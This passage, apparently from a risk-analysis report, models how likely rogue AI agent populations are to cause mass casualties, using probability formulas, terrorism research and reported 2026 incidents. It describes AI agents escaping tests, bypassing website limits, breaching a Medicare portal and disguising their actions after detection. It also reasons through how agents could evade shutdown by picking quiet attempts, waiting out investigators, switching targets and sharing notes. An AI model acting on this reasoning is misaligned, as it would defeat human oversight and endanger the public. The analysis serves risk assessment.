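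A benchmark also differs from a campaign of attacks. The researchers had 128 problems and could count how many the model solved, but a rogue population might have one plan of unknown difficulty, which either succeeds at some point or doesn't. The slow curve then describes how an observer's estimate of the cumulative risk should rise with the number of attempts, and it can't be observed directly because a single plan has only one outcome.

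### Where the correction weakens

All of this assumes that the attempts share most of their causes of failure. Agents running on different models would share fewer, since different models' errors are less alike than those of copies of one model. But mixing models reduces shared failures less than the number of models suggests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to only 44%. Failures were also more alike on unusual, extreme inputs than on typical ones, and a first-of-its-kind attack would be more like the unusual inputs. Sub-frontier agents might vary even less if most of them ran on the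 few best models that anyone can download.

Varying the method could matter more than varying the model. Suppose the agents divide a thousand attempts equally among ten approaches. Each approach independently has a 10% chance of being workable, and if it is, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The cumulative probability of success is then 48%, compared with 10% if every attempt uses the same approach and 63% if all attempts are independent. An estimate that derives *q* from the flaws of one approach can therefore badly understate the risk from agents that switch to another.

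Truly different approaches are hard to produce, though. Nogueira and colleagues asked models for unconventional solutions, and the programs failed on the same inputs about as often as before. Ron and colleagues likewise concluded that changing the tool, model and language did not count as using a different method. Approaches that look different may also depend on the same requirement. If every approach needs money and materials, and there is only a 30% chance that agents could obtain both without anyone stopping them, the risk can't exceed 30% however many approaches they try.

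The ceiling can also change, because workability depends on the defences and technology of the time. A single new weakness could make a hopeless approach workable for every agent at once. The geometry error in the programs that Ron and colleagues tested shows how one flaw can recur in software that appears to come from many sources. If defenders relied on such software, an attacker who found the flaw in one place could expect to find it in others.

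Suppose the agents make 100 attempts a year for ten years, and each year there is an independent 10% chance that some weakness makes their approach workable for that year. The calculation is the same as for ten separate approaches, and the answer is again 48%. A *q* of 10% for the whole decade is right only if whatever makes the approach fail today lasts all ten years. A fact of physics might last that long, but a gap in the agents' knowledge could disappear with the next model release, so an estimator should set *q* for the whole period and allow for changes that might occur during it.

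A shared weakness also affects the scale of the harm. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one success, but it doesn't change the average number of successes if the attempts continue after one succeeds. In the example with a 10% ceiling, a thousand attempts produce one success on average, just as independent attempts do, but with a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about ten.

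## Correcting for crackdowns after detected attempts

In every calculation so far, the agents can keep trying no matter how often they fail. But a failed attempt to kill thousands of people might provoke a response that ends the whole campaign.

### The chance of success before shutdown

The *shutdown chance*, *h*, is the chance that somebody detects a failed attempt and responds in a way that stops all further attempts. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability *p*, it fails and ends the campaign with probability (1 − p) × h, or it fails and leaves the agents free to try again. Let S be the chance that the agents succeed at some point, if they keep trying for as long as they can. After a failure without a shutdown their chance is still S, so:

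S = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

This formula has the same form as the one for retrying a single step, except that exposure now ends the whole campaign instead of one attempt. S doesn't depend on the number of years or the rate of attempts. With a *p* of 0.001, S is about 9% if *h* is 1%, and about 1% if *h* is 10%.

If there is time for at most *n* attempts, the risk is S × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − h))^n]. For a *p* of 0.001:

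| Attempts there is time for | No crackdown | h = 1% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

The campaign lasts 91 attempts on average if *h* is 1%, and about ten if *h* is 10%. A population ten times larger makes those attempts ten times faster but has the same final chance of success. Population size, which is hard to estimate, therefore matters much less if failures have consequences.

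Crackdowns also make it more worthwhile to make each attempt harder. Without a crackdown, halving *p* from 0.001 lowers the risk over 10,000 attempts only from 99.995% to 99.3%. If *h* is 10%, *S* is close to *p/h*, so halving *p* roughly halves the risk.

The correction is modest when there are few attempts. In Bunn's calculation, six attempts with a 5.6% chance of success each gave a cumulative risk of 29%. A 10% chance of shutdown after each failed attempt would lower that only to 23%.

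An estimator who also corrects for shared causes of failure has to apply both corrections in one calculation, because they partly remove the same attempts. In the earlier case, there is a 10% chance that every attempt has a one-in-100 chance of success and a 90% chance that none can work. Over a thousand attempts, correcting for shared causes alone lowers the estimated risk from 63% to 10%, and correcting for crackdowns alone, with an *h* of 1%, lowers it to 9%. Multiplying the two reductions would give only 1.4%. The correct figure is 5%, because the agents succeed before shutdown about half the time if the approach is workable.

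### What a shutdown requires

A failed attempt ends the campaign only if somebody notices it, investigators work out that rogue agents were behind it, and the response reaches every agent that would otherwise try again. The chance of shutdown after a failed attempt, *h*, is the product of the chances of these three steps, each conditional on the ones before. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, *h* is 2%, and with a *p* of 0.001 the agents succeed before shutdown 4.8% of the time. Perfect detection alone would lower that to 2.4%. Raising only the chance of reaching every agent, from 10% to 50%, would lower it from 4.8% to 1%.

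Detection has depended heavily on AI companies' records. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Detection was also easier because, Anthropic says, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents. Rogue agents would leave no such archive and would have good reason to delete any records that did exist.

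Defenders can detect an attack without realizing that an AI agent is behind it. In AISI's July test, somebody spotted that an agent's contribution to a public software project was malware. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how the agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity to continue. Defenders who thought the contributor was a dishonest human would have blocked the account and left the agent running.

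Reaching every agent is probably the hardest part, given that METR saw no decisive barrier to agents spreading across many hidden sites. If a response removes only the group that made the failed attempt, then *h* describes only that group, not the whole population. Suppose ten unrelated groups start up each year, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding before it is shut down. After ten years, the chance that at least one of the hundred groups has succeeded is 63%. So the limit on risk holds only if a shutdown also prevents replacements, which would be very difficult to do when groups start from model weights anyone can download.

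*h* also depends on how early attempts fail. Most would probably fail early, when there is little to see except an odd purchase or a minor break-in. If 90% of failures happen early and have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a shutdown, while the other 10% happen late and have a one-in-five chance, the average *h* is 2.1%. An estimator who considered only the late failures would put it at 20%.

On the other hand, investigators can connect one failure with another. If *h* starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the campaign lasts about 12 attempts on average instead of 91, and the agents' chance of success falls from 9% to 1.2%. This requires the agents to leave similar traces each time, which copies of one model may well do.

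### What delay costs

The formula also assumes that a shutdown is immediate. If the agents make *m* further attempts between the failure that gives them away and the end of the campaign, the total risk is:

S + (1 − S) × [1 − (1 − p)^m]

The best-documented delay in an AI case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later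 and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

A rogue population that made 50 attempts a year would make about 13 in 92 days. With a *p* of 0.001 and an *h* of 10%, that delay would raise the total risk from 1% to 2.3%. At 1,000 attempts a year, the population would make about 252 attempts during the delay, raising the total risk to 23%. Most of the risk from a population that acts quickly may therefore come after one of its failed attempts has been detected.

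Governments would surely move faster after an attempt at mass killing that they recognised as one than they did after this breach, which nobody treated as an emergency. But urgency can't shorten the time before anyone notices an attempt, and 54 of the 92 days had passed by the date on which OpenAI is known to have documented the breach. Australian agencies never detected it themselves. They depended on a company that could search its own records, and they would have no such company to rely on if the attacker were a rogue agent.

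### Responses that only make attempts harder

Most responses fall well short of a shutdown. Mueller was considering such partial responses when he argued that multiplying by a hundred attempts, as he had done, overstated the terrorists' chance of success. Defenders fix the weaknesses that a foiled attempt exposes, so the next group faces a harder task.

Suppose each failure leads to improvements that cut *p* by 1%. Successive attempts then have success probabilities of p, 0.99p, 0.99²p and so on, which add up to at most p/0.01, or 100p, however many attempts the agents make. With an initial *p* of 0.001, the expected number of successes can't exceed 0.1, so the cumulative probability levels off at about 9.5%. In general, if each failure cuts *p* by a fraction *c*, the limit on the expected number of successes is p/c.

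This is almost the same result as for a 1% chance of complete shutdown, which gave 9.1%. On average, a guaranteed 1% cut and a 1% chance of shutdown reduce the next attempt's chance of success by the same amount. The results differ more when *p* is large. With an initial *p* of 10%, the agents are practically certain to succeed eventually if each detected attempt only cuts *p* by 1%, but with a 1% chance of shutdown, they have an 8% chance of being shut down before they succeed.

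Mueller didn't need the argument for his own conclusion. He considered a hundred attempts, each with a one in 1,048,576 chance of success. Cutting that chance by 1% after each attempt lowers the total risk from about one in 10,500 to one in 16,500. The argument matters much more for a large population of agents, for which np could otherwise be ten or more.

Defenders can fix a weakness only if they notice the failed attempt and understand how the agents got as far as they did. If they learn from half of the failures, the average cut is 0.5% and the limit doubles to 200p. When a plan fails at its third step, defenders also learn nothing about gaps in the later steps. The agents may learn from the same failure, which would make their later attempts more likely to succeed. The limit holds only if each improvement makes the agents' next attempt harder, whatever form that attempt takes.

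### What crackdowns did to terrorism

Criminologists have tested whether government action against terrorists reduces later attacks (deterrence) or increases them (backlash). *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six British measures against republican violence between 1969 and 1992. It used a Cox proportional hazard model, which lets the risk of a new attack change from day to day and estimates how much each measure raised or lowered that risk.

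Only one of the six measures, a military surge of more than 30,000 troops called Operation Motorman, reduced the risk. Three raised it, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance: the internment of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals while handing responsibility for security to the local police, and the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar. The other two seemed to make no difference.

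The study mostly measures changes in *n*, because it tracks how soon the next attack came, not how likely an attack was to succeed. It shows that a forceful response can leave *h* near zero and also increase the number of attempts. None of the six measures ended the IRA's campaign, which continued until the 1997 ceasefire.

How far this carries over to software depends on what caused the backlash. If crackdowns angered people who then joined or sheltered the IRA, there is no close parallel, since deleting one copy of a model doesn't recruit another. But a crackdown that deleted many harmless agents might still make their owners more willing to hide them. The finding about scale may transfer better, because the one measure that reduced the risk of attack was large, while small, targeted actions did not reduce it.

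Six measures in one conflict are weak evidence, though, and governments tend to act when violence is already getting worse, so some of the later attacks might have happened anyway. There is little better evidence. LaFree told Insurance Journal (2006) that of about 20,000 studies of terrorism since the September 2001 attacks, only seven tried to test whether government strategies worked. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada also found almost no high-quality evaluations, and some signs that certain measures increase terrorism.

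The other well-known test concerns attackers who change their methods. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines six policies using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its model, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of each type of attack from recent counts of every type. The model also includes terms for the dates when policies began, which makes it possible to estimate how a measure against one type of attack affected the others.

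After airports installed metal detectors, the data showed the shift from hijackings to hostage-taking and assassination that Downes and Hobbs described, but also a fall in incidents involving diplomats. An earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed the detectors in 1973. Enders also looked at other attacks and found that they had replaced the hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*.

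The limit of 100p no longer holds if agents can switch to a route that the improved defences don't affect. Suppose the agents' best route starts with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt, and defenders reduce that chance by 1% after each failure. A second route has a fixed chance of 0.0001. After about 230 failures, the second route offers the better chance, so the agents switch to it. Over 10,000 attempts, the cumulative probability of success is then 66%, compared with 9.5% if only the first route existed. Most of that 66% comes from the second route.

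But the substitute for a mass-casualty attack may not be another mass-casualty attack. Kidnappings and assassinations kill few people at a time, and wouldn't count as catastrophes under any threshold in the thousands. If only one or two routes could kill on that scale, closing them would remove most of the risk of catastrophe, even if the agents turned to other attacks. Those attacks would still do harm. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists avoided protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the human cost was greater.

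The fall in diplomatic incidents is the more hopeful part of the result. Enders and Sandler found that some types of attack are complements, meaning that a measure against one also reduces the other. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a measure against something every route needs, such as money or computers to run on, because an agent couldn't escape the effect by changing its plan.

### Responses to the AI incidents of 2026

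In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into systems or acted on real websites without permission. The responses give some idea of how much AI companies and governments change after a warning, but they don't show what governments would do after a failed attempt to cause a catastrophe, because none of these agents was trying to cause one.

The response closest to a complete shutdown came when OpenAI permanently deactivated the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, which it could do because it controlled the weights and the computers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and delayed some releases, but that neither stopped development.

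The companies acted to shorten the delay. OpenAI introduced tools that should alert its security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems. It also built a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

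At 1,000 attempts a year, agents would make an average of 0.06 attempts in half an hour, compared with 252 in the 92 days of the Medicare case. If these tools work, they almost eliminate the risk that delay adds when agents run on the companies' own systems, but they do nothing about agents that run elsewhere.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in internal use. It responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This response is broader than closing the particular gaps Claude had used, because it removes a whole class of opportunities at once. However, tests without the internet provide less evidence about how a model behaves with it. Anthropic could take this step only because it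 controlled what its agents connected to, and nobody has that control over rogue agents.

The Australian government first closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He also announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had missed the breach. Richard Marles, his deputy, said that the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", and that the government was concerned because nobody had asked the agent to get past it. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack,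 creates task force* (2026).

Changes to the law take longer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time. The review also put forward options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027.

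A reporting duty would have addressed the worst failure in the Medicare case, the month that passed between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email. It would help less against rogue agents, because companies can report only what they see, and the duty would fall on AI developers, not on everyone who unknowingly rents a computer to a rogue agent.

The record of 2026 is mixed evidence about *h*. Companies and a government were willing to act on incidents that hurt nobody, sometimes to their own disadvantage. But their most effective measures relied on control over the agents, which nobody has over rogue ones, so these cases don't justify a high *h* for rogue agents.

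### Agents that hide, wait or stay quiet

Defenders may have a 10% chance of shutting down a population they can find, but some populations might be permanently out of reach. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *h* is 10% and a 10% chance that it is zero. With a *p* of 0.001 and time for 10,000 attempts, the risk is 1% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second, which averages to about 11%. Putting the average *h* of 9% into the formula would give only 1.1%. Most of the risk therefore comes from the small chance that crackdowns can't work. Using the average of an uncertain *h* understates the risk, whereas using the average of an uncertain *p* overstates it.

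Defenders may also get used to failures. The first attempt by a rogue agent would be front-page news, but the thirtieth might be a routine entry in a security team's log, particularly if the first 29 did no harm. If *h* starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value after each failure, there is a 36% chance that no shutdown ever comes, so given enough time, the agents' chance of success is about 36% instead of 1%. We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 whether attention fades like this, because most of them came to light within a few months of one another. Investigators who connect one failure with the next would raise *h*, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone is responsible for tracking the failures.

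Agents that understand the danger of detection could improve their chances by choosing attempts with a high ratio of *p* to *h* rather than the highest *p*, because *S* is close to *p*/*h* when it is small. Repeating an attempt with a *p* of 0.2% and an *h* of 5% gives them a 3.9% chance of success before shutdown. Repeating a quieter one with a *p* of only 0.05% but an *h* of 0.1% gives them 33%, if they have time for the thousands of attempts it may take. An estimator should therefore take *p* and *h* from the same kind of attempt, because combining the *p* of a bold plan with the *h* of a quiet one would overstate the risk.

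The agents could also wait until investigators lose interest. But waiting uses up time, and it doesn't help them if *h* stays the same. Suppose pausing for six months between attempts lowers *h* from 10% to 1%. Their eventual chance of success rises from 1% to 9%, but they can make only 20 attempts in ten years, so the ten-year risk is 1.8%. Even over a century, it is only about 8%. Waiting helps much more if the agents use the time to obtain a better model, because that raises *p*.

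Switching targets takes less effort, and the Medicare case offers a small example. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in. An alarm at the institute would have protected the portal only if somebody had passed on the warning before the agent moved, and the agent could move at any hour.

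## Correcting for learning between attempts

A failed attempt can alert the defenders, but it can also show the agents what to do differently next time. Over a long campaign, the agents' learning can greatly raise the cumulative probability of catastrophe.

### A model of learning by trying

The simplest model gives the k-th attempt a success probability of p1 × k^b, where p1 is the first attempt's probability of success and *b*, the *learning exponent*, sets how fast the probability grows with experience. If *b* is zero, the agents learn nothing and the formula for independent attempts applies. If *b* is 0.5, the hundredth attempt is ten times as likely to succeed as the first, and if *b* is 1, it is a hundred times as likely. The power-law form comes from manufacturing, where the cost of an item tends to fall as a power of the number already made.

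While each chance is still small, the chances add up to about p1 × n^(b+1)/(b+1), which takes the place of *np*:

cumulative probability ≈ 1 − e^(−p1 × n^(b+1)/(b+1))

For a p1 of 0.00001, or one in 100,000:

| Attempts | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 19% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

After ten attempts the three columns are nearly the same, because in each case the agents have almost certainly failed every time. Estimates of *b* therefore have to come from signs of partial progress, such as how far each attempt gets before it fails, rather than from waiting for successes.

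Learning also concentrates the risk in later attempts. If *b* is 1, the second half of the attempts contributes three quarters of the expected successes, so shutting the agents down early prevents the most dangerous attempts. With the same *b* and a 1% chance of shutdown after each failure, the agents' chance of success over 1,000 attempts falls from 99% to about 8%. That is still far above the 0.1% they would have with the same shutdown chance but no learning.

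No real learning curve rises forever. Suppose the digital steps of a plan succeed together 1% of the time and the physical steps 0.1% of the time, which gives the p1 of one in 100,000. If the agents get better only at the digital steps, *p* can never exceed 0.1%, however much they practise. The next table shows what such a limit does to the risk over 1,000 attempts:

| Highest value p can reach | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
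|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2% | 9.5% |

With the lowest limit, the agents' learning speed hardly matters, because they reach the limit within the first hundred attempts either way. Someone estimating the risk may find it easier to judge which steps practice can't improve than to guess an exponent.

*b* can also be negative, because agents would presumably try their most promising plan first, and later plans might be worse. A *b* of −0.5 lowers the risk over 1,000 attempts from 1% to 0.06%.

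### Improvement that comes from outside

A sub-frontier agent can also become more capable without making any attempts, when somebody releases a better open-weight model. This improvement raises *p* with time, not with the number of attempts, so it shouldn't be counted in *b*.

Suppose agents make 100 attempts a year for ten years, and *p* starts at one in 100,000 and doubles every year. The cumulative probability is 64%, compared with 1% if *p* stayed the same. About half of the expected successes come in the tenth year.

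A pause in attempts stops agents from learning from their own failures, but they can still improve if a better model arrives from elsewhere. If the agents in this example did nothing for nine years and made only the last 100 attempts, the risk would still be 40%. If they could learn only from their own failures, with a *b* of 1, 100 attempts would carry a risk of 4.9% whenever they took place. Disrupting early attempts therefore slows only learning from failure, and a decade with few attempts may be less reassuring than it looks.

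The two effects also multiply. Over the same 1,000 attempts, yearly doubling alone gives a 64% chance of success and a *b* of 0.5 alone gives 19%, but together they make success practically certain. An estimator has to avoid counting the same improvement twice. For example, Air and colleagues measured a gain in self-replication between two Anthropic models. That gain was improvement from outside, because the newer model had not learned from the older one's failed runs in the test.

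In a historical record, comparing newcomers with veterans in the same year shows whether improvement came from experience or from better tools or knowledge that everyone could get. If newcomers do just as well, it came from the tools or knowledge.

### Grants, startups and terrorist attacks

*Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of repeated failure. It covers 776,721 grant applications by 139,091 scientists to the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 startups involving 253,579 people, and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations from 1970 to 2017. Success meant winning the grant, taking the company public or selling it at a high price, or killing at least one person in an attack.

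If success were pure chance, later failures would be no better than earlier ones. To test this, the researchers compared the first attempt in a run of failures with the second-to-last attempt. For attacks that killed nobody, they measured quality by the number of people wounded. In all three fields the later attempt was better, so they rejected the pure-chance explanation.

Long runs of failures were more common than expected by chance, so steady learning doesn't fit either. If everyone improved with each failure, such runs would be rarer than expected by chance. A Weibull curve, the kind Hamilton fitted to AI agents' tasks, described the lengths of these runs well. A shape value of 1 would mean pure chance, and Yin and colleagues estimated 0.13 for terrorist groups.

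The researchers explain both findings with a model in which an attempt consists of many components, each with a score between zero and one. For each component, the person or group either reuses the best version from their last few attempts or makes a new one with a random score. The lower the score of the best remembered version, the more likely they are to make a new one. If the number of past attempts they remember is below a threshold, good versions get lost before they can accumulate, and quality soon stops rising. Above the threshold, quality keeps improving. In one simulated version, remembering one previous attempt led to stagnation and remembering two led to steady progress. Once memory is slightly above the threshold, extending it further does not speed up learning.

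The records show a similar split between those who improved after failing and those who did not. The researchers compared runs of failures that ended in success with runs that ended when the group or person gave up, defined as making no further attempt for at least five years. Both kinds of run contained about the same number of failures, so those who succeeded had not simply tried more times. Their first failures were also similar, but their second failures differed. Terrorist groups that later killed somebody wounded more people in their second failed attack than in their first, while the other groups showed no improvement. The time between failures also shortened only for those who later succeeded.

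Some groups may have been better from the start, which could also produce long runs of failures among the rest. The similar first failures count against this, but the terrorism comparison involved only 231 successful and 173 unsuccessful runs, so it could have missed a moderate difference. General progress in weapons or tactics is a less likely explanation, because the results held when the researchers reweighted the data to give every year the same overall success rate.

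The main difficulty in estimating the risk of catastrophe is that Yin and colleagues count an attack as a success if it kills at least one person, which is very far from killing thousands. The deadliest terrorist attacks on record, those of 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, so with a threshold of 10,000 deaths, every attack in the database would be a failure. They chose their definition because terrorists' aims vary too much for a better one. When they repeated part of the analysis with thresholds of 5, 10 and 100 deaths, the pattern held, but this check covered only the timing of attacks, not whether groups became more likely to kill that many people.

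Their "learning rate" of 0.64 for terrorist groups measures how quickly the gaps between failures shrink, so it isn't a value of *b* either. It is based on at most the first four gaps in each run, because few groups failed more often than that. Extending a curve based on so few gaps to a thousand attempts would be guesswork.

The split between stagnation and improvement is more useful than a midpoint. Suppose a rogue population is equally likely to stagnate (*b* = 0) or improve (*b* = 1). Over 1,000 attempts with the same p1 as before, the average risk across the two cases is 50%. Using the midpoint, *b* = 0.5, would give only 19%.

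### Attacks that come faster but kill no more

Other researchers have measured learning by the time between attacks. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran et al., 2011) studied the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq. In many provinces, the gap between fatal days shrank as a power of the number of fatal days so far. The exponents varied widely around about 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, the hundredth gap is a tenth as long as the first.

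Johnson and colleagues explain this as an arms race, like the Red Queen effect in evolutionary biology, in which a species has to keep adapting just to hold its place. They assume that the insurgents' lead over the army rises or falls one step at a time with equal probability, and that fatal days become more frequent as the lead grows. The typical size of such a lead grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives the exponent of 0.5. The exponent would be 1 if the army never adapted and close to zero if it matched every move.

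The theory also covers provinces where the army kept the lead, which would have had few fatal days. Only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days to produce a curve. The published exponents therefore come mainly from places where the insurgents were doing well, and the average for all attempts at insurgency would be lower. In Iraq, the trend reversed around the time of the American troop surge, and the gaps between fatal days generally lengthened afterward.

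Johnson and colleagues' exponent of 0.5 can't be used directly as *b* in the learning model, because it is based on a count of fatal days, which are successes, whereas the model counts attempts. If the insurgents attacked at a constant rate, and the gaps between fatal days shrank only because each attack was more likely to kill, a timing exponent of 0.5 would imply a *b* of 1. If the chance per attack never changed and the insurgents simply attacked more often, the same data would imply a *b* of zero.

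Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, argue for the second reading. They analysed 910 groups and found that the median time to the next attack fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 after its twelfth and 21 after its twenty-fifth. They think this happens mainly because groups grow. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan in parallel. Each cell takes as long as before to plan an attack, but a group with ten cells attacks ten times as often. Clauset and Gleditsch object that the Red Queen theory doesn't connect its abstract race to anything measurable, whereas their theory predicts that larger groups attack more often, which the available estimates of group size support.

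They also checked whether groups' attacks become deadlier with experience, and found no sign of it. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks. Very large attacks were as likely to come from inexperienced groups as from experienced ones.

This is compatible with what Yin and colleagues found. Practice may help a group get from killing nobody to killing somebody without helping it get from a handful of deaths to thousands. In the learning model, experience raised *n* and left the chance of a catastrophe per attempt roughly unchanged. The evidence is weaker for the largest attacks, though, because they are so rare that even a substantial effect of experience on them might not show up in the average. Many groups also avoid killing on a large scale because it would lose them support,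 so their records are weak evidence about attackers who want as many deaths as possible.

The finding about growth applies only partly to AI agents. A failed attempt wouldn't bring a rogue population new recruits, and the population could grow without attacking anyone. But Clauset and Gleditsch thought that the need for human planning kept terrorist attacks from being mass-produced, and that even attacks on computers would not scale up without advances in general artificial intelligence. Agents that plan for themselves remove much of that limit on *n*.

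### Aum Shinrikyo

Averages over hundreds of groups don't show how a single group learns from failure. Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that kept trying to cause mass casualties. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed its efforts from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Their study, *Aum Shinrikyo*, came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

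Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attempts mostly failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that in 1990 the cult released what it hoped was a deadly toxin near an airport, Japan's parliament and other targets, even though its own tests on mice had shown no effect. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 the cult made several attacks with a different biological agent, changing its preparation along the way, but these also harmed no one. It then returned to the first toxin and failed again. The US National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) describes the cult's repeated attempts to mine uranium and buy Russian nuclear technology, which were also unsuccessful.

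By contrast, its nerve gas attacks became deadlier. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, lists three within about a year. In the first, in March 1994, the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. The second killed seven people in Matsumoto that June. The third, on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killed thirteen and injured more than 5,500.

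Three attacks on different kinds of target can't establish a learning curve, even though deaths rose from none to seven to thirteen. The cult's most useful lesson seems to have been to change its approach rather than improve the one it had. None of its attacks was a catastrophe, even with a threshold as low as 100 deaths.

Analysts draw different lessons from this. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the failure of a rich, dedicated and motivated group as a sign that large-scale biological attacks are much harder than many people claim. Danzig and colleagues put more weight on persistence. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error," they wrote, in a passage that Fox News' *Study* quotes. Both can be right, because more time helped the cult with a workable approach, but years of effort on approaches beyond its abilities achieved nothing.

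The case also shows why attackers can learn little from failure. Bleek thinks that any one of several problems would have been enough to defeat the biological attacks. Solving one of them would have made no difference that the cult could see, so it had no way to tell a real improvement from a useless change. Even after interviewing the people involved, the researchers could only suggest which problem was the most likely cause. With flaws like these, *p* stays near zero until the attackers have fixed the last one and then jumps, rather than rising smoothly as k^b.

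The cult's leader drew an odd lesson from all this, which was that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### What sub-frontier agents could learn

An AI model's weights don't change when an attempt fails, so unless somebody retrains the model, a new copy has no information about what earlier copies did. To learn without retraining, agents have to leave later copies something to read, such as notes on what went wrong or a working program for a step they have mastered.

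Agents that learn by writing notes have a major advantage over human learners, because every copy of an agent can read the same notes at once. A population of agents can also keep its notes, and the experience recorded in them, when it switches to a better open-weight model.

In the learning model, if groups of agents share what they learn, *k* counts the attempts made by all of them. Suppose ten groups each make 100 attempts, with the usual p1. With a *b* of 1, the cumulative probability is 40% if each group learns only from its own failures and 99% if they share everything. With a *b* of 0.5, the figures are 6.5% and 19%. These figures are for attempts made one after another. If the agents launched all 1,000 at once, none could learn from the others, and the risk would stay at 1%.

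In 2026, without retraining, agents built on one another's work by reusing accounts in AISI's July test and sharing files before the attack on Hugging Face. These were digital tasks, where an agent could usually tell within moments whether something had worked.

How much agents learn from a failure depends heavily on that kind of feedback. Even with it, the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested often got stuck on one wrong answer, although they could see their earlier answers. Agents also stagnate in Yin and colleagues' model, but there the cause is a short memory.

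A failed attempt at mass casualties would usually provide much worse feedback. If materials never arrive, the agents may not know whether the supplier became suspicious, the payment failed or the police stepped in. If a plan reaches its last step and nothing happens, they may learn no more than Aum Shinrikyo did. With a *b* of 1, the risk over 1,000 attempts falls from 99% to about 40% if only one failure in ten teaches the agents anything, and to about 6% if only one in a hundred does.

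Written notes also can't fully capture hands-on skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented his study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). An agent that works through hired or deceived people learns only what they notice and report. They keep the skill, and the agent loses access to it if they leave or go to prison.

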